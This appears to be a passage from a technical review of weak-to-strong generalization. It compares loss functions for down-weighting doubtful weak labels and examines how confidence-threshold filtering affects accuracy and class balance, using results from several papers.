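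*SwS* (2025) instead uses the student to check consistency. A weaker teacher supplies answers to synthetic mathematics problems, and the student attempts each problem repeatedly. The method drops problems on which the student consistently disagrees with the teacher and keeps those on which the student struggles but sometimes gives the teacher's answer. Training on the remaining problems improved the student further. Repeated attempts make this filter less restrictive than keeping only labels that match the student's most likely answer, because an occasional match can save a correct label on a hard problem, but the filter still discards correct labels that the student never reproduces.

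## Can the loss function discount doubtful labels?

Guo and Yang's weights come from the supervisor's repeated answers and stay fixed throughout training. A loss function can instead change each label's influence as the student learns, without dropping any labels.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known example is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let $q$ be the weak label's probability for yes and $p$ the student's. The loss is

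$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(q, p) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat h, p) ,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction against a label, and $\hat h$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is the same as training on one mixed label, $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha\hat h$. Suppose the student is 90% sure of yes and the weak label is 20% yes. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student toward 20%, which would reverse its answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and the student's answer rounded to 100%, the mixed label is 80%, so the student becomes only slightly less sure. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the mixed label is always on the same side of 50% as the student's rounded answer. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through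 training. From then on, a weak label can't directly reverse the student's answer to the question it labels, although training on other questions still can.

Burns and colleagues adjust the cut-off for rounding in each batch, rather than fixing it at 50%, so that exactly half of the examples round to yes. This stops a student that leans toward one answer from reinforcing that answer everywhere. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. It assumes that the classes are balanced. If only 20% of the correct answers in a batch are yes, the rule rounds at least 30% of the batch to the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, and they report that confidence losses worked poorly on highly unbalanced data. For such data, they suggest estimating the share of each class from the weak model's predictions.

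With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. It also overfitted less. When the gap between the models was large, using gold labels to choose when to stop added 15 points of PGR to ordinary training but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss.

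The confidence loss depends on the student making predictions independently of the weak label. In one test, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into each prompt, so the student could copy it without using the question. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) was then about 0% with ordinary training and 5% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a weight for each image. Their formula simplifies to

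$$\beta = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_s} ,$$

where $p_s$ is the student's probability for its own top class and $p_w$ is its probability for the supervisor's top class. If the two models agree, $\beta$ is 0.5. If the student gives 90% to its own answer and 5% to the supervisor's, $\beta$ is only 0.05, so nearly all the weight goes to the weak label. As printed, the formula therefore relies most on the supervisor when the student confidently disagrees, which is the opposite of its stated purpose.

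The results were still slightly better than with a fixed weight. The largest gain over ordinary soft labels was on CIFAR-100, where PGR rose from 48% to 56% with Burns and colleagues' fixed-weight loss and to 58% with the adaptive weight. Most of that gain thus came from including the student's own answers rather than from adapting their weight.

### How a label near 50% pulls on the student

With ordinary cross-entropy, a label's pull on the student's log-odds is $q - p$, which we can split into two parts:

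$$q - p = \left(q - \tfrac12\right) - \left(p - \tfrac12\right) .$$

The first part is the label's contribution, which is small when the label is doubtful. The second part pulls the student toward 50%, and its strength doesn't depend on how doubtful the label is. A 55% label therefore makes a student at 90% less sure, because the label contributes only +0.05 while the pull toward 50% is −0.40.

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the label and the prediction:

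$$L_{\text{rev}} = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) .$$

Its pull on the student's log-odds is

$$p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{1-q} .$$

With reverse cross-entropy, the direction of the gradient depends only on which side of 50% the label is on, so the prediction that minimizes the loss for a 55% label is 100% yes. In effect, the loss rounds the soft label to a hard one and weights it by its log-odds. The weight is 0.20 for a 55% label, 1.10 for 75% and 2.94 for 95%.

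A close relative is reverse KL divergence, which subtracts the entropy of the student's prediction from reverse cross-entropy. Its pull is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the label's log-odds and the student's, so it stops when the student matches the label, as ordinary cross-entropy does. The pulls toward yes compare as follows:

| Label | Student | Ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
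|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% yes | 50% yes | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 55% yes | 90% yes | −0.35 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 95% yes | 50% yes | +0.45 | +0.74 | +0.74 |
| 95% yes | 90% yes | +0.05 | +0.26 | +0.07 |
| 5% yes | 90% yes | −0.85 | −0.26 | −0.46 |

Reverse cross-entropy doesn't give doubtful labels more weight. When the student is undecided, a 55% label pulls equally hard under all three losses. The losses differ when the student is confident, because reverse cross-entropy no longer pulls it back toward 50%. As the last row shows, reverse cross-entropy also weakens the pull of a confident label that contradicts a confident student, which helps only if the student is right.

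Collision cross-entropy, $-\log\left(qp + (1-q)(1-p)\right)$, matches ordinary cross-entropy for hard labels and has zero gradient when the label is exactly 50%. In image segmentation, *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* (2025) found that reverse and collision cross-entropy both tolerated much more label uncertainty than the ordinary loss, and that collision cross-entropy worked best. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried a loss with the same gradient, using a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. It beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the auxiliary confidence loss.

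### Using reverse cross-entropy only where it helps

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and reverse cross-entropy on doubtful labels by shrinking every weak label toward 50%. In the most extreme case, every label was between 49.95% and 50.05%. Accuracy fell quickly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy.

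The formulas suggest why. If the student is at 60%, the ordinary pull is about −0.10 whether the label leans slightly toward yes or no, so the label has almost no influence. The reverse pull is tiny but always has the right sign. Xu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Reverse cross-entropy produced smaller gradients, but their direction varied less from batch to batch, and the student moved farther from its starting point.

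These labels were extremely underconfident, since shrinking them changed the stated confidence but not the answers. A real supervisor's doubtful labels may be wrong nearly half the time. Xu and colleagues therefore propose confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, which applies reverse cross-entropy only to the least confident labels:

1. Measure each label's confidence as its distance from 50%.
2. Set a threshold so that a chosen share of the labels (5%, 10%, 20% or 30%) falls below it.
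3. Use reverse cross-entropy below the threshold and ordinary cross-entropy above it.

*Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compares this with symmetric cross-entropy, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019 for noisy labels. Symmetric cross-entropy has no threshold and applies a weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy to every label. With a hard label, the reverse loss would include the logarithm of 0, which the paper replaces with −4, as the original method does. The reverse loss is then four times the total probability that the student gives to other answers.

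With soft labels, the effect depends on the weights given to the ordinary and reverse parts of the loss. If a label is 55% yes, the student's best prediction is 55% with ordinary cross-entropy alone, 60% if both parts have equal weight, and 83% if the reverse part has ten times the weight. Xu and colleagues tried five combinations of weights within this range.

Their main results are accuracies on two sets of paired chatbot responses. In CAI-Harmless the better response is the more harmless one, and in HH-RLHF it is the more helpful one.

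| Data | Supervisor → student | Ordinary | Reverse | Auxiliary confidence | Confidence-adaptive | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | GPT2 → GPT2-Medium | 93.05 | 93.00 | 92.81 | 93.44 | 93.32 |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT2 → GPT2-Large | 93.88 | 94.55 | 94.51 | 94.78 | 94.63 |
| CAI-Harmless | GPT2-Medium → GPT2-Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 95.40 | 95.62 | 95.58 |
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 96.45 | 95.93 | 96.40 | 96.75 | 96.50 |
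| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 95.65 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | 96.48 | 95.75 | 96.13 | 96.58 | 96.13 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT2 → GPT2-Medium | 66.15 | 66.44 | 66.21 | 66.18 | 66.65 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT2 → GPT2-Large | 67.69 | 67.97 | 67.73 | 67.82 | 67.97 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT2-Medium → GPT2-Large | 67.93 | 68.13 | 68.08 | 68.11 | 68.53 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 68.45 | 69.08 | 68.80 | 69.20 | 69.25 |
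| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 67.73 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-7B → Qwen-14B | 67.90 | 69.13 | 69.20 | 69.78 | 70.85 |

Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.3 points on CAI-Harmless and 1.0 on HH-RLHF. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 66.03% to 69.20%, while on CAI-Harmless it rose from 96.03% to 96.08%, or two more correct answers out of 4,000. Some of the larger gain only made up for an unusually low baseline. With ordinary cross-entropy and the same supervisor, the 14B student scored 66.03% on HH-RLHF, below the 7B student's 68.45%.

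The threshold isn't clearly necessary. Symmetric cross-entropy scored best or tied for best in five of the six HH-RLHF comparisons, with an average gain of 1.3 points. The confidence-adaptive loss scored best in every CAI-Harmless comparison.

Reverse cross-entropy alone is riskier. It lowered accuracy in five of the six CAI-Harmless comparisons and did badly on ImageNet, where one student's accuracy fell from 61.70% to 44.67%. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the student's probability for each starts at around 0.1%. The reverse pull on a class is proportional to that probability, so the student probably learned too slowly. The confidence-adaptive loss made no difference for that student, but it raised a stronger student's accuracy from 66.68% to 70.03%.

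The comparison favors losses with tunable settings, because Xu and colleagues report the best of four settings for the confidence-adaptive loss, five for the symmetric loss and six for the auxiliary confidence loss. If chance alone made the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of four would be about 0.3 points above average, which equals the whole average gain on CAI-Harmless. The auxiliary confidence loss had the most settings but still averaged slightly below ordinary cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless.

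Xu and colleagues also don't report a student that dropped the least confident labels. Under reverse cross-entropy, a 55% label's pull never exceeds 0.05, so using that loss on labels near 50% is almost the same as dropping them. Some of the gains may therefore be evidence that mild confidence filtering helps.

### Reverse KL and noise-robust losses

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue for reverse KL for a different reason. Ordinary cross-entropy heavily penalizes a student for giving very little probability to any answer that has some probability under the supervisor, whereas reverse KL penalizes it for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the supervisor. With reverse KL, a student that can't match all the supervisor's probabilities will therefore put most of its own on the supervisor's top answer,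 which helps if the other probabilities are mostly noise. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, the only kind they tested, because these have only one other answer.

They also prove that a student trained with reverse KL has lower error than its supervisor, with a gap at least as large as the divergence between the two models. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct function, and that it can represent the average of any two functions it can represent. Xu and colleagues point out that modern classifiers typically violate the second assumption.

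Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gains were small, however, and the results for larger Qwen2.5 models give a rough estimate of the noise. Forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy have identical gradients when the labels are fixed, yet their scores differed by up to 0.3 points. On those models, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

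Yao and colleagues sometimes found much larger differences when they corrupted the labels further. When they swapped the yes and no probabilities on 30% of the labels, one student scored 81.6% with ordinary cross-entropy and 90.0% with reverse KL. For two other teacher-student pairs, the gain was only about a point. Each figure comes from a single run, and they warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

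Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more losses in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*. With the original weak labels, most did about as well as ordinary cross-entropy. When 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped, squared Hellinger distance, which can't exceed a fixed maximum, was the most robust. Its advantage shrank when they added the auxiliary confidence term.

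*A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) summarizes the theory behind such results: losses resist label noise if they are bounded or symmetric. For a yes-or-no question, a loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant $C$. If a random fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell + e\,(C - \ell) = (1-2e)\,\ell + eC ,$$

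where $\ell$ is the loss on the correct label. As long as $e$ is below one half, the noise rescales the loss but doesn't change which predictions are best. Mean absolute error, which for a hard label is proportional to one minus the student's probability for it, has this property, while cross-entropy doesn't.

Generalized cross-entropy lies between the two. If the student gives probability $p_y$ to the weak label, the loss is

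$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,r}}{r} , \qquad 0 < r \le 1 .$$

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as $r$ approaches 0 and equals $1 - p_y$ when $r$ is 1, where $p_y$ is the probability the student gives the weak label. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,r}$, which makes it a smooth version of small-loss selection. With $r = 0.5$, a label the student gives 81% probability has a weight of 0.9, and a label it gives 4% has a weight of 0.2.

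In 2023, Burns and colleagues found no improvement from generalized cross-entropy. One likely reason is that the theory behind this loss assumes random errors, whereas a weak model's errors depend on the input. Most of the large gains from robust losses in the two papers led by Yao also come from labels flipped at random, so they may be poor evidence of how well these losses handle a supervisor's own mistakes. Later work applies generalized cross-entropy only to a confident subset of the labels.

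### Do soft labels discount doubt too much or too little?

The earlier calculation suggested that calibrated soft labels already give each label the right weight, but the success of reverse cross-entropy seems to suggest that ordinary cross-entropy gives doubtful labels too little weight. The two can be reconciled by separating how strongly a label favors one class from how strongly it pulls the student's prediction toward 50%.

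For an undecided student, only the vote matters, and the best loss depends on the supervisor's calibration. Reverse cross-entropy weights the labels by their log-odds. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, this gives a signal of about 4,740 if the supervisor is calibrated, slightly below the 4,820 of ordinary cross-entropy. With the overconfident supervisor, reverse cross-entropy gives the stronger signal, about 4,620 compared with 4,120, because ordinary cross-entropy discounts that supervisor's doubtful labels too little. The supervisor reports 99% for its best group and 90% for its worst. The log-odds of 99% are about twice those of 90%, so the doubtful group counts for relatively less under reverse cross-entropy. However, log-odds weights have no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can have a large effect.

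The problem is different when the student can already answer many of the questions correctly. A 55% label may be perfectly calibrated for the supervisor, but it is a poor target for a student that gives the correct answer 90% probability. Training on such labels harms the student by pulling its confidence toward 50%. Reverse cross-entropy, the auxiliary confidence loss and a filter all reduce or remove this pull, which gives them an advantage when the student is much more capable than its supervisor, as in the experiments where the auxiliary confidence loss helped most. They also have an advantage when the supervisor is underconfident about everything, as in Xu and colleagues' shrinking test.

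Ordinary cross-entropy is the better choice when the question itself is uncertain. If people are split 55 to 45 over which of two responses is more helpful, then 55% is the correct prediction, and reverse cross-entropy would train the student to be certain. For preference data, these papers report accuracy, which depends only on which response the student favors, so their results would not reveal this overconfidence.

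## How does recovered performance change with the threshold?

Unlike the loss functions in the previous section, a stricter threshold leaves fewer weak labels to train on, but a larger share of them is correct. We would therefore expect performance to rise and then fall as the threshold gets stricter. Most experiments fit this pattern, but the gain at the best threshold ranges from zero to almost nine points of accuracy.

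### Very strict filters

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles. These experiments were preliminary, with little tuning, and the paper gives no scores for them.

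The signal formula from earlier suggests why such a strict filter would stop helping. With hard labels and random errors, $N$ labels of accuracy $a$ have a signal of $N(2a-1)^2$. A filter that keeps a share $r$ of them has a signal of at most $rN$, even if every label it keeps is correct. It therefore can't beat the full set once

$$a > \frac{1+\sqrt{r}}{2} .$$

This limit is 72% for a filter that keeps 20% of the labels and 61% for one that keeps 5%. A filter that keeps half of the labels could still help at 75% accuracy, as long as more than 85% of the labels it kept were correct.

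These limits are close to what Burns and colleagues observed, but the match may be partly coincidence. Their soft labels for the language tasks were usually well calibrated, and under the formula's assumptions such labels don't need filtering. The formula therefore doesn't explain why filtering helped at 60% accuracy.

### Milder filters on mathematics problems

Shi and colleagues tested a wide range of thresholds on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B. The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each of 7,000 GSM8K questions and 6,000 MATH questions. The most common answer became the label, and its share of the ten was the confidence, so a threshold of 70% keeps a question if at least seven solutions agree. The figures are accuracies:

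| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.20% | 27.2% | 62.39% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.37% | 27.2% | 68.68% | 21.2% |
| 40% | 79.51% | 29.8% | 70.96% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 78.99% | 30.0% | 69.74% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 31.4% | 70.35% | 15.8% |
| 70% | 80.28% | 34.4% | 71.11% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 80.06% | 33.2% | 69.14% | 15.0% |
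| 90% | 80.13% | 32.6% | 68.38% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.16% | 22.6% | 67.55% | not reported |
| *Weak supervisor* | 74.80% | 23.8% | 48.36% | 11.4% |
| *Strong ceiling* | 80.36% | 33.2% | 75.66% | 19.6% |

(The paper's text gives 18.2% and 34.0% for Llama 3 on MATH without a filter and at the best threshold. The table's 27.2% and 34.4% are the figures that match the reported PGR.)

At the best threshold, PGR on GSM8K rose from 7% to 99% for Llama 3 and from 51% to 83% for Deepseek. Llama 3's PGR rose more even though its accuracy rose less (5.1 points, against 8.7 for Deepseek), because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 5.6 points for Llama 3 and 27.3 for Deepseek.

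On GSM8K, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Llama 3's scores at thresholds from 30% to 90% span only 1.3 points, so we can't tell which of these thresholds is best. Its gain over using no filter is more convincing, at about three standard errors of the difference. Deepseek's scores vary a little more, but the evidence for a peak at 70% is still weak.

Most of the gain on GSM8K also appears at the loosest threshold. Llama 3 gained 4.2 of its 5.1 points at 30%. The filter probably removed few questions at that setting, because a supervisor that is right three-quarters of the time will usually give the same answer at least three times in ten. Much of the gain may come from using the most common of ten answers as the label, if the unfiltered student learned from single answers. The filtering also discards solutions that have no valid answer or don't show their steps.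 Comparing the filtered student with one trained on the most common answer to every question, with badly formatted solutions removed, would show how much the threshold itself adds, but Shi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

This concern applies less to Llama 3 on MATH, where a 30% threshold did not change accuracy, but each further step up to 70% raised it. The total gain was 7.2 points, or about two and a half standard errors with only 500 test problems.

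### Where performance falls

The drop in performance at high thresholds is clearest on MATH. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 32.6% to 22.6% when the threshold went from 90% to 100%, leaving the student slightly below its supervisor. Deepseek did best with a threshold of 30%, the lowest tested, and at 60% or higher it did worse than with no filter.

Shi and colleagues also tested three of the Deepseek students on 5,000 MATH problems, where the standard error is only about half a percentage point. The students scored 20.0%, 17.6% and 16.8% at thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50%, so the early decline isn't due to the choice of the 500 problems in the smaller test. The decline could still reflect differences between training runs, since Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs. The best filtered student scored just below the strong ceiling (20.1%) on the larger test, but above the ceiling on the smaller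 one.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that strict filters remove hard and unusual questions. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 at the strictest threshold. Counting and probability shrank from 10.79% to 4.31% of the training data, so a question on this topic was about 40% as likely to survive as the average question. To recover some of what the filter removed, they had the trained student answer the discarded questions and then retrained on its consistent answers as well. This raised the best Llama 3 score on GSM8K from 80.28% to 81.50%.

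The training set also shrinks as the threshold rises, but Shi and colleagues don't report by how much. The loss could be severe for Deepseek on MATH, where its supervisor answered only 11.4% of the test problems correctly. If the supervisor did about as well on the 6,000 training questions, only about 700 of its labels were correct, so a filter that left mostly correct labels can't have kept many more than that. This may be why the best threshold was so low for the weakest supervisor, which otherwise seems to have the most to gain from strict filtering.

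To separate the effect of example difficulty from that of dataset size, Burns and colleagues trained models on gold labels, varying the maximum difficulty while keeping the number of examples fixed. Including harder examples generally improved accuracy on language tasks, though it could hurt small models. In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles improved overall but did no better on hard puzzles than before training.

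Uzunoğlu and colleagues made a similar comparison with weak labels, between a random sample of chess puzzles and a sample of the same size and similar purity that contained more easy puzzles. The easier sample raised accuracy by 2.7 points for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.0 point at 8 billion and 2.2 points at 14 billion. An easier training set thus seems to hurt mainly the more capable students, which matter most in weak-to-strong training.

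Size had a much larger effect in the same chess experiments. Here the students trained on the puzzles that a learned reliability score ranked highest, or on equally many puzzles with gold labels:

| Training puzzles | 1.7B, weak labels | 1.7B, gold labels | 4B, weak labels | 4B, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.1% | 18.6% | 30.2% | 28.4% |
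| 25,000 | 27.4% | 23.8% | 33.5% | 38.7% |
| 50,000 | 25.4% | 23.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |

Accuracy collapsed with fewer than 10,000 training puzzles even when the labels were gold, so no filter could have prevented the collapse by choosing better labels. Above 25,000 puzzles, the number of puzzles had little effect on accuracy. These students could not solve any puzzles in the required format before training, and a student that already knows the task would need fewer examples.

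### Why filtering helped in one paper and not the other

Shi and colleagues also tried filtering on yes-or-no questions, using the supervisor's probability as its confidence. Qwen-1.8B supervised two larger Qwen models on PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and on the justice questions from ETHICS. It was right 90.4% of the time on PAWS and 71.3% on ETHICS:

| Task | Student | No filter | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
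|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Qwen-7B | 91.39% | 91.31% | 91.28% | 91.31% | 90.93% |
| PAWS | Qwen-14B | 92.60% | 92.45% | 92.48% | 92.90% | 92.29% |
| ETHICS | Qwen-7B | 75.80% | 75.68% | 76.70% | 75.82% | 76.31% |
| ETHICS | Qwen-14B | 77.53% | 77.72% | 78.50% | 77.63% | 77.39% |

Filtering lowered accuracy in 9 of the 16 cases, but the average change was a gain of 0.1 points. The only threshold reported for a third task, science questions, was 60%, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points for one student and 0.8 for the other. These results are close to what Burns and colleagues found on similar tasks, so the two papers' findings differ much less than their main results suggest. The effect of filtering seems to depend more on the kind of task than on who ran the experiment.

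No experiment isolates the reason, but several differences probably contribute. One is that training on every weak label works worse for reasoning tasks, so a filter has more room to improve performance. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) concluded that this approach is effective for classification but falls short on complex reasoning. Shi and colleagues took their training questions from that paper, and the results fit its conclusion. Without a filter, Llama 3 recovered only 7% of the gap on GSM8K, whereas the Qwen students recovered 38% to 45% on PAWS and ETHICS.

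Agreement may also be a better guide to whether an answer is correct when there are many possible answers. If a supervisor guesses at random ten times on a yes-or-no question, at least seven of its answers will match 34% of the time. On a mathematics problem, unrelated mistakes will rarely lead to the same number, so seven matching answers are much stronger evidence.

Soft labels could also be part of the explanation, since a student that learns from a written solution gets the full text whether or not the supervisor was sure. But Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess, where they used hard labels, so soft labels can't explain everything.

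The share of labels kept probably matters too. Burns and colleagues discarded at least 80% of the labels, while the milder thresholds on GSM8K probably kept most of them. This difference can't explain the results on PAWS and ETHICS, where mild thresholds didn't help much either.

Label accuracy is not directly comparable between the papers, because random guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on GSM8K. Llama 3's supervisor was about 75% accurate on GSM8K, a level at which Burns and colleagues found no benefit, but labels with that accuracy contain very different amounts of information for the two kinds of question.

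### Comparisons with a fixed amount of data

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested confidence in the same way as agreement between supervisors, against a random sample of equal size. The table shows the change in accuracy from choosing the supervisor's most confident labels:

| Task | Comparisons | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 8 | +0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | +0.2 points | −0.5 to +1.1 |
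| Chess puzzles | 8 | +2.7 points | −0.6 to +9.9 |

Filtering by confidence clearly helped only in chess, and even there one student accounts for almost half of the total gain. Inaccurate supervisors alone don't explain why chess differs, because the supervisors on mathematics were also very inaccurate. The figures also overstate the benefit of filtering for anyone who could train on the whole pool of weak labels, because they leave out whatever performance is lost by training on fewer labels.

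A better confidence score might help more. On the multiple-choice questions, putting five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt before computing its confidence raised the average gain from 0.1 to 1.5 points, though the examples may also have improved the labels.

In distillation, where the teacher is usually the more capable model, higher purity can hurt even when the number of examples stays the same. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) collected 16 solutions per GSM8K question from each of 15 teachers, removed those with wrong answers, and repeated the correct ones until there were 16 again. A one-billion-parameter student did worse when trained on the filtered solutions than on the originals. The repeated solutions offered less variety, and some discarded ones may have contained useful reasoning despite a wrong final answer. Filtering would also remove any question that the teacher never got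 right.

*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) kept the number of training steps the same at every threshold. Its student learns from a teacher only on problems that the teacher passes often enough in five attempts. Accuracy on all three competition tests peaked when the teacher had to pass at least three of the five attempts, with gains of 1.9 to 3.7 points over no filter. When the teacher had to pass all five, accuracy on one of the tests fell to 52.0%, about two points below the unfiltered student. The gains are small for tests with so few problems (the 2025 AIME has 30), but the rise and fall can't come from a difference in the number of training steps.

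### Sweeps in other settings

Performance also peaks at an intermediate threshold when a model trains on its own output. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) trained a coding model on problems where its sampled programs behaved consistently. Label purity kept rising as the entropy threshold tightened, but performance peaked at a threshold of 0.3 and then declined, so the threshold with the purest labels did not produce the best model.

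*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that performance can stay nearly the same across a wide range of thresholds. The experiment used 10,000 synthetic pairs, analogous to images with captions, of which only 30% were correctly matched. The error was 16.5 with no filter and fell to between 8.7 and 9.9 when the filter kept 20% to 50% of the pairs, with differences in that range mostly within the noise. Keeping 10% gave an error of 11.8, and keeping 1% gave 28.8, much worse than no filter. When the filter kept half of the pairs, at least 40% of those kept were mismatched, yet this worked as well as any stricter setting.

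The best threshold can also depend on what other data the student has. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a student learned to classify medical images from a mixture of gold labels and weak labels from a vision-language model. A confidence filter kept about 51% of the weak labels. The kept labels were 83.6% accurate, compared with 72.8% for the full set. The signal formula predicts that this filtering increases the weak labels' signal by about 11%.

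In the experiment, the filter lowered AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 for students with 20 or fewer gold labels and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 for those with 50 or more. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The paper's explanation is that students with few gold labels need the extra weakly labeled data, while those with more are held back mainly by bias in the weak labels.

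## What does filtering do to the balance of classes?

As in semi-supervised learning, a single threshold removes more labels from the classes the supervisor is less confident about, often the rare ones. *Revisiting Class Imbalance for End-to-end Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2023) reports that, in object detection, few labels for underrepresented classes pass a high threshold, while lowering the threshold makes the labels for common classes noisier.

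Suppose a weak supervisor correctly labels 8,000 examples as class A and 2,000 as class B. If 70% of the A labels and 30% of the B labels pass the threshold, 5,600 A examples and 600 B examples remain. Class B falls from 20% of the data to 9.7%.

The student learns the new shares along with the task. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two pass rates. If the examples that pass are typical of their class, Bayes' rule gives

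$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x,\text{kept})}{P(B\mid x,\text{kept})} = \log\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} + \log\frac{r_A}{r_B} .$$

The last term is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The student now gives A a 70% probability on an input that is equally likely to be A or B, and it answers B only if the true probability of B is above 70%.

In practice, the examples that pass the filter aren't typical, because the supervisor's confidence depends on the input. A student that distinguished inputs as finely as its supervisor could still learn the right odds for the kinds of input that remain after filtering. So 0.85 is only a rough guide, and the student is most likely to lean toward A on the kinds of input that the filter removed.

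### Three reasons for uneven classes

Besides the filter, classes can be uneven because the true shares are uneven or because the supervisor predicts one class too often. *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case of over-prediction. The largest class in the data had 150 times as many images as the smallest, but in a semi-supervised model's pseudo-labels the ratio was 1,046 to 1. That model was training on its own labels, so its bias could grow during training, while a frozen supervisor's bias can't.

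We can correct the filter's effect on class balance without gold labels, because we only need to count the weak labels of each class before and after filtering. But we can't use these counts to tell how much of an imbalance is real and how much comes from the supervisor over-predicting one class. Suppose 7,500 of 10,000 examples are really A, and the supervisor recognizes 95% of A examples and 65% of B examples. It then labels 8,000 examples as A. A supervisor that recognizes 95% of A and 80% of B also labels 8,000 as A if 8,000 really are. To tell these cases apart, we need some gold labels, outside knowledge of the true shares, or calibrated probabilities, whose average equals the true share.

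Imbalance that exists in the real data may not need correcting. If 80% of the inputs the student will receive in use belong to class A, training on 80% A gives it the correct base rate.

### Undoing the filter's effect

One remedy is to keep the same percentage of each class. *Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Adaptive Thresholding* (Guo and Li, 2022) does this with a method called Adsh, which applies an ordinary threshold, such as 0.95, to the largest class and measures the share that passes. It then keeps the same share of every other class, starting with the most confident labels. In the example, Adsh keeps 5,600 A labels and 1,400 B labels, so B stays at 20% of the labels.

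The single threshold had rejected the extra 800 B labels, which may be much less accurate than the first 600. If 95% of the first 600 are correct but only 60% of the other 800, the purity of class B falls to 75%.

Weighting avoids those doubtful labels. It keeps the single threshold and gives each surviving label of class $c$ the weight

$$w_c = \frac{1}{r_c} .$$

Weights of 1.43 for A and 3.33 for B bring the total weights back to 8,000 and 2,000. Uneven weights make training noisier. If all the labels are correct, the earlier signal formula gives about 5,530, compared with 6,200 for equal weights. Weighting also can't restore any kinds of B example that the filter has removed entirely.

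Logit adjustment instead corrects the student's output after training. If $z_c$ is the student's raw score for class $c$, $\pi_c$ the class's share of the training data and $t_c$ its target share, the adjusted score is

$$z'_c = z_c - \log \pi_c + \log t_c .$$

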